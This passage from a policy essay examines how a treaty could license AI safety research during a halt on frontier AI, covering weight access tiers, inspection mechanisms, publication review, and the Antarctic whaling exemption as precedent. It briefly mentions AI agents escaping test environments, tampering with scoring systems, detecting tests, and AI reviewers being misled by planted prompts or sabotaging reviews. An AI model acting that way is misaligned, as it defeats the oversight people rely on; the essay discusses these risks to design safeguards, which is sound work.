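| Access | What the researcher may do | Work that needs it | Security | Staff checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Send prompts and read answers | Most evaluations | A log of all exchanges and a limit on their volume | Proof of identity and an institution that takes responsibility |
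| Inspect | Measure what happens inside the model | Interpretability | The researcher's code runs at the facility and only small results leave | Background check and a list of financial interests |
| Modify | Change the weights inside the facility | New alignment methods, models trained to misbehave | Secure rooms, no personal devices, a second person's approval for each run | A fuller check, repeated every year |
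| Copy | Move the weights elsewhere | Transfers between declared facilities | Encrypted weights and a record at both ends | A few named custodians |

Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to "structured access", by which they mean controlled access by a limited group of users, but they think protecting weights from theft still needs significant work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* goes further and says company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. The safest course is therefore to grant the lowest level of access that the research needs, and very little research needs a copy of the weights.

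The hardest boundary to maintain is the one between inspecting a model and copying it, because a researcher who can read every weight can in principle record them all. A limit on outgoing data would help. The weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB, so if only 1 GB could leave the facility each day, smuggling them out would take more than five years. The same limit does almost nothing to protect ideas, because a better training method might fit on a single page, which a researcher can memorize.

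Staff vetting therefore matters, but it is imprecise. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of all their personnel, yet scientists have not established that they work for screening, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out. Checks on employment history, finances and conflicts of interest are more defensible. Vetting by nationality will be contentious. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could restrict research through its existing rule on "deemed exports", which requires an export licence for sharing controlled technology with a foreigner. An American alignment group might then need a second government permit before a Canadian colleague could read its code.

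These conditions make sense only for models that are still secret. Anyone can already copy an openly released model, so guarding the original achieves nothing. A project that modifies an open model needs to guard only the new version, and only if that version can do something the original could not.

### What inspections can and cannot establish

The most thorough survey of possible checks is *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which Aaron Scher, one of the writers of the MIRI draft, wrote for a 2026 workshop on technical AI governance. He lists 28 mechanisms, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, and ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. He did not test them. Several would apply directly to a licensed project:

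| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Review of training code | That a run on declared chips used no new method relevant to frontier AI | What happened on undeclared chips |
| Readings of power and memory use | Whether chips are probably training a model or running one | In most cases, whether the research is of a forbidden kind |
| Monitoring of prompts and answers | Whether people or AI agents are openly working on restricted research | Whether they have disguised the work |
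| Tests of the finished model | That an unexplained gain in capability needs investigation | An upper limit on what the model can do |
| Signed statements from employees | Who is responsible if a statement proves false | Anything about a competent and determined cheat |

Scher considers secret data centres the greatest difficulty. Researchers can test many ideas on fewer than eight H100s, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. A group that discovered something in secret would still want large, monitored clusters to scale it up, so he thinks reviewing the training on those clusters for unfamiliar methods is especially useful.

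A safety exemption would weaken this check, because the review relies on unfamiliar methods being suspicious on a declared cluster, and a licence would allow them. A company could develop a better training method on a hidden cluster, describe it as alignment research, and apply for a licence to try it on a large model. The certifying body should therefore ask where a method came from. Scher's list includes records that inspectors can request, such as meeting notes and code changes. An honest group can usually show months of failed experiments, which a cheating company would have to invent, along with a plausible account of the chips used to run them.

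Auditors inside the organisation can check such an account better than meters can, because they can ask questions and notice who avoids them. Under the MIRI draft, these auditors would come from the United States and China. Both countries could also interview researchers, while the researcher's own government watched for misconduct. The resulting reports are supposed to keep sensitive information confidential, but they go to the Executive Council, so a company should assume that the government of its main foreign rival will read them. Auditors from a third country would reduce this problem, and companies would have less reason to obstruct them.

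AI systems that do research make verification harder in some ways and easier in others. Today a covert project needs chips and some of the few people who can advance the frontier, and those people can expose it when they talk, travel or change jobs. Scher argues that once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips. AI systems are easy to copy, and smaller ones may run on consumer hardware. Inspectors could no longer rely on watching a few thousand experts.

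At a licensed project, however, AI systems doing research may be easier to supervise than human researchers. Inspectors could record every prompt, every tool an agent used and everything it wrote, which would be intolerably intrusive for a human employee. Scher notes that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections. An automated reviewer would have to read most of the material, and it could miss disguised work, be misled by a prompt written for that purpose, or even sabotage the review. Inspectors would also need proof that the review took place every time.

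Scher also discusses preventing the creation of AI systems that can do AI research. An agreement might, for instance, limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research ability. These rules would conflict with automated alignment research, which needs models that are good at coding and AI research. Carlsmith's plan for using a halt would be impossible under them unless the certifying body could approve a few capable models for use at monitored sites. Since nobody can yet reliably estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities, approval would have to depend on how well the site was contained.

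### When a safety test causes the harm

Testing AI agents can harm outsiders, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Apollo Research cites the case to argue that evaluators should be present during development. The case also matters for how a certifying body judges the experiments.

An accident of this kind can happen during a safety evaluation of an existing model, without a large training run. The MIRI draft barely restricts running existing models, and safety evaluations are the first activity it names as suitable for an exemption. An official using the purpose, method or output test would probably admit a project that measures how well agents can hack. The certifying body therefore has to judge an experiment's containment separately from its value for safety, and even a project that trains no models may need strict conditions.

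Researchers watching an agent's results may not notice that it has left the test environment. Someone outside the research team should watch network traffic during a test and have the authority to stop the test at once.

A licence could set other conditions too. Before the first run, someone who did not build the test environment should try to reach the outside world from it, since its builders may overlook their own mistakes. Agents should not be able to communicate with one another unless the experiment requires it. They should also have no access to the scoring system, because an agent might tamper with it to raise its score. The licence should require the group to warn anyone its agents may have harmed, and should name the person who will give the warning.

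After an accident at a licensed project, the certifying body should suspend every project that uses the same containment until someone has checked the containment, and let evaluations with a different set-up continue.

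## Review before publication

A project can meet every condition of its licence and still weaken the compute cap by publishing its results. Inspectors can count chips and guard a model's weights, but the appendix of a safety paper may describe a training method that needs less compute, and any reader can try it on chips that inspectors don't know about. The certifying body must therefore also decide who may read the results.

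A ceiling on each project's capability gain is not enough, because readers can combine the results of many projects. Suppose six papers each cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.2, or about two months of normal progress. If the gains multiply, together they cut it by a factor of about 3 (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). A hidden cluster of 16 H100s that needed two years to match a run at MIRI's ban threshold would then need eight months. The real factor would probably be smaller, because gains from different methods often overlap. Even so, the certifying body should keep a running total of the gains from the work it has released.

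### Four outcomes for one paper

In a hypothetical case, a licensed group trains a "critic", a model that points out mistakes in a stronger model's answers, and shows that human supervisors catch far more errors with its help. The group also finds that the critic can pick out the training examples a model learns most from. A developer who trains only on those examples reaches the same capability with two-thirds of the computation, a gain of about four months.

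| Outcome | What happens to the paper | What safety researchers can do | What a hidden project learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The group publishes everything, including its code | Repeat and extend both results | The whole recipe |
| Release with parts removed | The group publishes the critic but leaves out the selection of training examples | Repeat the oversight result | How to build the critic, and perhaps a hint of its other use |
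| Release to vetted readers | Named researchers read the full paper and promise not to pass it on | A few can check both results | Nothing, unless a reader leaks it |
| No release | Only the group and the certifying body keep copies | Nothing | Nothing, unless one of them leaks it |

The certifying body could combine two of these options, with a shortened paper for the public and the full one for vetted readers. That looks like the best choice, but it works only if the two results can be separated. Anyone who builds the critic might think of using it to choose training data, so leaving that use out may only delay its discovery. If the saving came instead from an unrelated change to the training code, the paper could omit the change with almost no loss to safety researchers. The certifying body could test a proposed cut by asking a few researchers who have not seen the original to work out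 what is missing from the shortened paper.

### What MIRI's draft forbids

Article VIII(4) of the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids states to "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research". Its examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing such research. The list is long so that nobody can escape the ban by dividing a project among countries, as a company in one country might do by hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

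The ban covers only research that the technical body classes as prohibited. States must monitor controlled research and open it to the technical body's review, but the article does not say whether researchers may publish it. If officials class the critic project as controlled, the group could post its paper as soon as it is finished. Officials might then move the selection method into the prohibited category, which would make it illegal to teach a method that thousands of people had already read about. A licence could close this gap by requiring the group to submit the paper before posting it. If officials instead prohibit the whole project from the start, nobody may repeat the experiment to check the paper's claims, including the one about oversight.

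Researchers may also discover a prohibited method by accident. Article IX(1)(c) requires each state to set up secure infrastructure for reporting and containing such discoveries, and to share the reports with the technical body's Research Controls division. Scher and colleagues mention two possible models: the US Department of Energy's incident reporting system and the US government's instructions for handling spills of classified information.

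This channel gives researchers somewhere to take a dangerous result, but it could also spread the result. Every member state has a representative in the division, and Article X gives the United States and China everything the technical body receives. A British group that reported a much cheaper way to train models might be handing it to the two governments best placed to use it. The report would be safer if it gave only the size of the gain and the general kind of method, and the details stayed sealed in Britain. Scher and colleagues mention a rule that an intelligence agency may not pass on shared information without the originator's permission. Such a rule would support this approach, but negotiators would have to make an exception to Article X to use it.

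### Nuclear secrets and free speech

Scher and colleagues take their main precedent from the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data for all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such data was secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm. This doctrine is called "born secret" because the information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without access to government files. The Act punished unauthorised disclosure with fines and imprisonment. In 1954 Congress changed the law so that companies could receive some of the data and build a civilian nuclear industry.

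MIRI's publication ban is narrower than a born-secret rule for AI would be, because it applies only once officials have classed a kind of research as prohibited. A born-secret rule would prevent researchers from posting a paper before anyone had classified it, but it would also make every paper on training methods secret until an official cleared it. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Much of the relevant knowledge is already in private hands.

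Another cited precedent, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, is a better model for licensing. It lets American agencies impose secrecy orders on patent applications that affect national security, and forbid inventors to use their inventions. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography over the decades. An invention is open unless an official decides otherwise, so officials have to justify each order individually.

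American courts have not settled whether the government may suppress information that private citizens produce. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. *United States v. The Progressive* might have let the Supreme Court decide whether the born-secret doctrine violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but the government dropped the case as moot, so the Court never ruled.

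An American alignment group that refused to withhold a paper could raise the same question about a treaty. A licence would probably strengthen the government's case, since the group would have accepted review in exchange for chips or models it could not otherwise use. But a researcher who found the same method on a home computer would not have agreed to review. Until a court rules, China could reasonably doubt an American commitment to prevent publication.

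### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to review dangerous research just before publication concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus. It rarely infects people, but about 59% of known human cases had been fatal. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Both teams had made mutant viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to predict how flu will spread among people. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both studies.

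The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises the American government, reviewed the manuscripts that autumn. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusion, that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government passed this on as a non-binding request, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). Paul Keim, the panel's chair, expected the details to get out eventually but hoped a delay would give vaccine and drug developers a head start. According to Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the panel also feared that publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely.

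The journals were willing to remove details from the papers only if the government found a way to give those details to scientists who needed them. By the following March, no such system existed. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) calls the need for one "critical" and notes that many of the obstacles were legal.

The authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February, clarified their findings and revised their papers. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. Both papers came out that year. *Science* devoted a whole issue to H5N1 and let people read it without a subscription, as the blog emptywheel noted.

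The twelve members in the majority thought the mutations in Fouchier's experiments did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six in the minority thought they did, and that the paper would make misuse possible in the near term. The majority also expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, while the minority doubted that the mutations would match those that arise in nature.

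If 18 experts with the same manuscript could disagree on such a basic point, reviewers of AI papers will too, especially about how a small gain will grow in a larger model. The researchers' explanations helped change the panel's recommendation, so a certifying body should hear from a group before restricting its paper. It should also choose its vetted readers and settle the legal terms before the first difficult paper arrives. The NSABB wrote that officials should identify such problems early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready. For a licensed project, this means agreeing on publication terms in the application.

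The comparison with AI is imperfect. Misusing the flu papers would have required a skilled laboratory, whereas a training method can spread as code that works immediately. But exploiting the method usually takes many chips, which a treaty would monitor. It is also hard to tell whether the final decision was right. Emptywheel called the panel's fears "entirely unfounded" when the *Science* paper appeared, but that was far too soon to know.

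### Plan A's rule that research be public

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which lets frontier development continue at monitored sites for some years, takes almost the opposite position. It would have nearly all frontier AI research published immediately. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls this "total research transparency". Model weights, records of a model's internal activity, some training data and some training settings would stay secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, explains in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that ordinary customers' conversations would also stay private. Anyone could request the rest, including code and AI systems' written reasoning, and every answer would go into a public database. Outsiders could also buy computing time at the research sites and run experiments on partly trained models.

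Plan A tries to keep model weights from leaking, but not ideas. It limits the data leaving a site to about 1 megabyte per second. At that rate, sending out the weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters would take 23 days, and a thief would have to hide them in traffic that everyone can read.

One argument for publication is that it would speed up safety science, because most people who could do alignment research have no access to the latest models or evidence. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee describes how secrecy hampered the organization's Frontier Risk Report. METR had to justify in advance why each fact it wanted to publish was relevant to misalignment, which left little room to discover unexpected problems. For months, only a few of its staff could see and discuss all the information. When they could finally talk to more people, new considerations quickly came up.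 This is one evaluator's account, but the arrangement it describes was close to release to vetted readers and had considerable drawbacks.

Publication should also expose dangerous practices. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a regulator consists of a few people who may lack expertise or come under a company's influence. Under current secrecy, the only other experts with up-to-date information work for the companies they would have to criticise. If the training records were public, rival companies, academics and courts could examine them too. They might find, for example, that a company had trained its model to favour a political candidate.

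Enforcement also becomes easier, because a company that wanted to disguise a forbidden training run would have to fool everyone who might analyse its records, not just a small team of auditors. It would also gain less from risky research if competitors could copy the results immediately. A commenter on *AI 2040* objects that being first is a bigger advantage than this suggests. The objection has some merit, since a company that understands its own method may be months ahead of one that has only read about it.

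The plan concedes that companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them publicly, and that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the rule. It says research transparency would be unnecessary if states shut down large-scale AI research altogether, because nobody would discover new algorithms. But researchers working under a safety exemption would still discover some, so states would have to decide what to publish.

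### How much secrecy protects

The case for secrecy depends on how well it works. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Developers publish nearly all research | about 67% |
| Researchers work inside a secure site but can go home, and auditors release edited reports | about 47% |
| Researchers may not leave the site or send information out | about 14% |

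The first figure is below 100% partly because some progress consists of large datasets that do not spread easily. Staff at a licensed project would presumably go home in the evening, so the second arrangement is the closest match. On these figures, secrecy would reduce leakage from two-thirds to about half, a small benefit for such a burdensome restriction.

However, the authors call the estimates very rough and say they are not security experts. The estimates also don't cover when a leak happens. A method that leaks after three years helps a hidden project much less than one it can read immediately, so secrecy can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails.

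Its value also depends on what outsiders could do with the method. Plan A accepts that publication will help hidden projects but considers bad regulation a greater worry. Scher and colleagues worry that a breakthrough could make AI development possible on hardware that nobody can monitor. Either judgement could be right, depending on the paper. A 1.5-fold gain would still leave a small hidden project far behind, but a 30-fold gain could make the compute cap nearly useless. The commenter on *AI 2040* adds that a new technique might make existing open models dangerous, in which case a hidden project might need little training.

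Another commenter on *AI 2040* points out that publication is irreversible, while officials can lift secrecy later. This is a good reason to hold back a doubtful paper for a fixed period, though delay also sets back alignment researchers. It is a weak reason to hold the paper back indefinitely, because if the critic works, every developer without it is supervising its models less well than it could.

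### Replication and trust

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose each competent reader independently has a 5% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a paper. Ten vetted readers would have a 40% chance of finding it, while a hundred readers of an openly published paper would have a more than 99% chance. The difference would be smaller in practice because readers tend to miss the same flaws, but it still matters when developers may rely on the paper's findings to control a powerful model.

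Vetting also excludes people nobody would think to invite. In the flu dispute, the virologist Vincent Racaniello argued that "scientific unknowns" with a fresh view often do the best experiments (Zimmer 2011, *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*). This argument is strongest for small experiments, because under MIRI's limits few outsiders could repeat a large training run even with the full paper.

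Even without review, companies might not publish their research. After the release of ChatGPT intensified commercial competition, leading AI companies began telling employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. A certifying body could require licensed companies to publish their safety results, with any dangerous parts removed. The public might then learn more from a company's licensed work than it does from the company today.

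Trust between states may be the greatest difficulty. In 2012 a majority of the NSABB feared that other countries would think the United States was withholding information useful for public health, and would cooperate less on pandemics. MIRI's draft could create a similar grievance. India and Brazil would have promised not to train large models, but they would know that the United States and China could read about every efficient method that licensed projects discovered. They might suspect that the safety exemption was helping the two powers stay ahead.

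Publishing everything would remove that suspicion, but the METR employee acknowledges that it would also give away extremely valuable company secrets and much of the American lead over China. A less damaging remedy would be to include scientists from other countries among the vetted readers. Each year, the certifying body could publish each project's safety results and the combined capability gain from all licensed projects, without breaking the gain down by project. The foreign scientists could then confirm that the total was accurate and that the withheld passages contained nothing else of value to safety research.

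## Whether a safety label would shelter capability work

Countries that hold no licences might suspect that safety projects were keeping capability research alive for the countries that do. The argument behind this suspicion has four premises:

1. Developers and states gain from continuing capability work during a halt.
2. Safety projects and capability projects can look alike.
3. Reviewers cannot reliably tell them apart.
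4. People can carry the gains out of the licensed project and use them elsewhere.

If all four are true, some capability work will probably continue under the safety label. A certifying body that wants to prevent this has to make at least one of them false.

### How strong the premises are

A halt makes a small technical lead more valuable. In ordinary competition, a training method that saves two months of work is soon out of date, but if competitors have stopped development, the company that has it keeps its lead until the halt ends.

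The best objection is that most people obey the law. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once states made it a crime, though he calls the figure speculative. This is a good answer to the fear of secret laboratories but a weaker one here, because a licence removes the penalties and stigma that would cause the fall. A researcher who would never join an illegal project might join a licensed project without asking how else its results could be used.

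The main evidence that safety and capability projects look alike is the correlation Ren and colleagues found between safety and capability benchmarks. But they also define safety research as work on goals that can be measurably separated from general capability, so they evidently think such goals exist. Testing an existing model for dangerous abilities does not look much like building a better one. The resemblance is most plausible for new training methods and for research on supervising stronger models.

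Reviewing those projects would be hard because, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, it is inherently difficult to predict where research will lead. Testing the finished model would only partly help, because models are increasingly able to detect tests. Reviewers don't have to predict everything, though. They can check whether a plan makes sense for its stated aim, and later whether the group followed it. If a project with a registered plan turns out to have done restricted research, either officials misjudged the plan or the group departed from it, so a group that cheated would have few excuses.

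A researcher can easily memorise a training method and carry it away. Profiting from it is harder, because many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. To test it at scale, a company would usually need monitored clusters, where inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method. That would make the method hard to exploit during the halt, but the company could leave it unused, and so hidden from inspectors, until the halt ended or collapsed.

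### Disguise, spillover and drift

Capability work could end up under a safety licence in three quite different ways.

One risk is that a company deliberately disguises capability work as safety research. It might want a cheaper way to train models, for example, but apply for an exemption to study deception. Several people inside the company would probably know, so whistleblowers are the natural remedy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

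Capability spillover can happen even when researchers are honest. For example, a group trying to make models less deceptive might develop a method that also makes training cheaper. A whistleblower would have no secret to reveal, and the group itself may not notice the gain. The certifying body has to measure the gain or rely on the group to report it.

Drift begins with a sound project that was correctly approved. The safety experiment stalls while a side result looks exciting, so the group spends a little more of its compute on the side result each month. After a year, the group is mostly doing work that nobody approved, though no single decision looked like a violation. AI agents that choose each experiment based on the last could drift much faster than people. The remedy is to compare the work with the plan regularly and require the group to apply again if the two have diverged.

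People who reply that AI safety researchers are honest address only the worry about disguise. Spillover and drift are probably more common, and penalties will do little to prevent them.

### The exemption for scientific whaling

The closest legal precedent is an exemption that Japan used to hunt whales in the Antarctic. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) recounts its history. Article VIII of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946) lets each member government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions as it "thinks fit", and the rest of the convention does not apply to whales killed under a permit. The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee reviews and comments on each proposed permit but cannot block it.

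In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986 and began a research programme called JARPA the following season. JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. One of its stated purposes was to provide a scientific basis for settling the dispute over the moratorium. An alignment licence would similarly permit a forbidden activity in order to produce the science that might end the ban.

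Its successor, JARPA II, started in November 2005, a year before the Scientific Committee's final review of the first programme. The annual target for minke whales roughly doubled to 850, give or take 10%, and the plan added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. These are the catches recorded in the International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches*:

| Season | Minke whales | Share of the 850 target | Fin whales |
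|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 856 | 101% | 10 |
| 2006/07 | 508 | 60% | 3 |
| 2007/08 | 551 | 65% | 0 |
| 2008/09 | 680 | 80% | 1 |
| 2009/10 | 507 | 60% | 1 |
| 2010/11 | 171 | 20% | 2 |
| 2011/12 | 266 | 31% | 1 |
| 2012/13 | 103 | 12% | 0 |
| 2013/14 | 251 | 30% | 0 |
| Total | 3,893 | 51% | 18 |

The fleet killed no humpbacks, because the commission's chair had asked Japan to leave them alone. Japan blamed the other shortfalls on a fire aboard its main ship, sabotage by activists, and the fact that the ship couldn't haul in large fin whales.

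The programme's scientific output was small. By the time the International Court of Justice examined it, the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan cited two peer-reviewed papers from it. Neither paper addressed the programme's aims, and together they used data from nine whales. Japan also cited three conference presentations and eight papers for the Scientific Committee, six of which were cruise reports. It argued that nobody could fairly judge the output before the programme's first scheduled review, and its expert witness testified that the work had already produced valuable information.

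### The 2014 judgment

Australia brought the case in May 2010. The Court decided that a government's own opinion could not settle whether its permits were for research. It asked first whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation, including the killing of whales, were reasonable for achieving its stated aims.

In setting this test, the Court declined to define scientific research, rank the importance of the aims or decide whether Japan had chosen the best method. Officials could have motives besides research, and Japan could sell the meat. But the research aims alone had to justify the scale of the killing, so Japan could not kill extra whales to pay for the research.

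The judges accepted that JARPA II was broadly scientific research but found that it failed the test. Japan produced no evidence that it had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. In its plan, Japan barely explained the choices that led to a target of 850, although other choices would have made the target much smaller. The targets of 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year were too low, because by Japan's own calculation one of the central research questions required at least 131 of each.

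Japan also kept the same targets each year while catching far fewer whales. It undermined its case for a target of 850 by arguing that the smaller catches could still yield useful results. The Court also noted that the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the programme was "necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat".

On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more for JARPA II. The case had taken almost four years, during which the fleet killed 791 minke whales.

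### What Japan did next

Japan promised to comply and caught no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then proposed a new programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales a year for twelve years. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which also held the JARPA II permits, drew six guidelines from the judgment and lists them in *NEWREP-A (New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean)*. They include testing non-lethal methods, explaining the sample size and setting an end date. The institute describes the programme's aim as preparing for future commercial whaling.

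An expert panel found that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. In October 2015, Japan told the United Nations that it would no longer accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea, according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015). Such disputes would instead go through the procedures of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

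The new programme went ahead that season and killed its target of 333 whales in each of its four years. That target was far below JARPA II's 850, but JARPA II had killed an average of only about 198 a year in its last four seasons. The programme that followed the Court's guidelines therefore killed more whales each year than the one the Court had stopped.

In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the convention. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) complained that members interested only in protecting whales had never properly reconsidered the moratorium, which was due for reconsideration by 1990. Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019, with a first limit of 383 whales according to *Understanding Japan's Resumption of Commercial Whaling under International Law*. Commercial whaling continues under limits that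 the Fisheries Agency of Japan plans to review in 2027 and 2030. The Scientific Committee never reviewed the results of NEWREP-A because the programme ended early.

Japan's complaint is relevant to AI, whatever one thinks of whaling, because a ban with no credible prospect of ending puts growing pressure on its exemptions. If states never agreed on conditions for ending a halt on AI, companies and governments that wanted it to end would probably try to fit more and more work under the safety licence.

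### Where the comparison fails

Article VIII let Japan license its own whaling, whereas several designs for AI licensing would give other states a veto. The whaling case is therefore strong evidence against national licensing without an outside check, but weaker evidence against a joint system.

Whaling was also the easier case because meat and data are different things, so a court could see that the programme produced far more meat than the data required. In AI, the safety result and the capability gain may be the same training method. A project could use only the compute it needed, answer its safety question and still make prohibited capability gains. The Court's test is useful against projects that use safety as a pretext or drift from their stated purpose, but it does little about capability gains that come from genuine safety research.

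Whales are also easier to count than ideas, and their populations could probably recover from the limited damage done by a few more years of hunting. Nobody can recall a training method once it spreads, so a ruling after four years might come too late. There might be no ruling at all, since neither the United States nor China currently accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Frontier AI is also worth vastly more commercially than whale meat, so the temptation to cheat is much greater.

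### The Court's test as questions for an AI licence

A certifying body could still borrow most of what the Court examined:

| What went wrong in JARPA II | Question for an AI project |
|---|---|
| Japan barely explained why it needed 850 minke whales | Why does the experiment need a model of this size and this many training runs? |
| Japan had not studied non-lethal methods | Did the group try a smaller model, or one that already exists? |
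| The targets stayed the same when catches fell | If the group used less compute than it requested, has it revised its plan? |
| The programme had no end date | When does the work stop, and what should it show by the halfway point? |
| The two papers did not address the aims | Do the results answer the safety question in the application? |
| There was little cooperation with related projects | Do other safety researchers use the results? |

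The question about size matters most, because the largest model in a series uses most of the compute. Suppose a group asks to train five models to find out whether deception grows with scale. The first would use 10^21 FLOP, and each later model would use ten times as much as the one before. The fifth would take 10^25 FLOP, about 90% of the total, so officials should ask what it would reveal that the first four could not. A good answer would be that deception appeared only in the fourth model and the group needs to know whether it gets worse. "Larger models are more realistic" is a weak answer because it would justify any size. Since the group can't give the good answer until it has tested the fourth model, officials should license four models and consider the fifth when the results are in.

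An experiment can also be too small. The target of 50 fin whales was a bad sign because a sample that small could not answer the question that supposedly justified it. Likewise, if a group trains one enormous model with no control, it will have a powerful model but little evidence about whether its safety method works.

The main weakness of such questions is that applicants learn what reviewers want to read. Japan designed NEWREP-A to address the Court's criticisms one by one, and the experts were still not persuaded that killing whales was necessary, but Japan could legally disregard their advice. The certifying body should therefore be able to refuse an application that answers every question but answers one badly.

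### A ceiling on total licensed compute

The body could limit the combined compute of all licensed projects as well as the compute of each one. The combined limit would hold even if reviewers made many mistakes. If it were 10^25 FLOP a year, and every licence holder cheated and pooled their allowance, they would have at most about 1% of the computation that GPT-6 Astra probably required.

A ceiling on safety teams' compute would be especially valuable in a pause that let those teams take over the compute that capability teams gave up. The ceiling could stay at the amount safety teams used before the pause, or rise slowly as inspectors gained experience.

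A compute ceiling does much less to prevent the discovery of better methods, because many need only small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate of roughly 10^21 FLOP or less for such experiments, and a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would leave room for 10,000 efforts of that size. The body should set a separate, much lower limit for projects that develop new training methods, and let evaluation and interpretability use most of the total.

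A ceiling also makes licences scarce. States would argue over their shares, and large companies would lobby for most of the allowance. But scarcity would give honest groups a reason to report disguised projects, which would use up compute those groups wanted.

### Separating licensed staff from product teams

To make it harder for researchers to take capability gains to commercial models, a licence could forbid them to work on those models during the licensed research and for a period afterwards. They would use separate offices, code and computers from the commercial team. Companies already check network activity and entry records for employees who secretly hold a second job, and inspectors could use the same kinds of records to check that the two teams stay apart.

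The rule would also have to cover managers. An executive who supervises both teams can pass on a method in one sentence, perhaps without realising it came from the licensed project. AI agents are easier to separate than people, because an operator can erase what an agent learned during a project. But the company must also keep the agents' records out of the training data for its next model.

It is hard to say how long researchers should be kept out of product work after a licensed project ends. A year is often enough in a fast-moving industry, because what a departing employee knows goes out of date. During a halt, hardly anyone else is making progress, so what a researcher knows when she leaves a licensed project may be just as valuable three years later. Keeping her out of product work until the halt ended would protect that knowledge better, but many good people would refuse the job on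 those terms.

Separating licensed projects from product teams would also harm safety work. Alignment researchers learn from the teams whose models reach customers, and a safety method helps only if it is used outside the licensed project. The certifying body should let researchers share methods with the product team after publication review, and let product teams share problems and data with researchers at any time. The rule would barely affect a university group with no product team, which is a reason to favour such groups when a project doesn't need a company's expertise or unreleased models.

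### Audits of results and loss of licence

Auditors should compare a project's results with its registered plan and investigate any capability gain that the declared work does not explain. The certifying body could also require sworn statements from at least five employees in different divisions, a number that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives as an example. This would make it riskier for a company to disguise capability work as safety research, because more people would have to lie.

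The timing of audits matters as much as their content. JARPA II began before the review of its predecessor was complete, and NEWREP-A ended without any review of its results. A certifying body could avoid both failures by releasing compute in stages, each conditional on an audit of the last, and by refusing to license a follow-up project until the review of the first is finished.

The threat of losing a licence deters a company only if the company has enough to lose. If a company expects to keep the gain from cheating nine times out of ten, cheating is profitable on average unless the penalty is at least nine times the gain. Cancelling one project is unlikely to cost the company that much, but losing every licence and all access to monitored chips might.

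The penalty should also apply to the organisation and the people who ran the project. The Court's order covered permits for JARPA II, and the same institute soon ran a similar programme under another name.

Harsh penalties for honest spillover would be a mistake, because groups would stop reporting it. A group that reports promptly should keep its licence while officials restrict the method. A group whose work has drifted should stop until it has an approved plan for its current work. The certifying body could revoke all of an organisation's licences only when the organisation has concealed something. Failure to report would then also be the clearest way to distinguish spillover from disguised capability work.

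### How small spillovers add up

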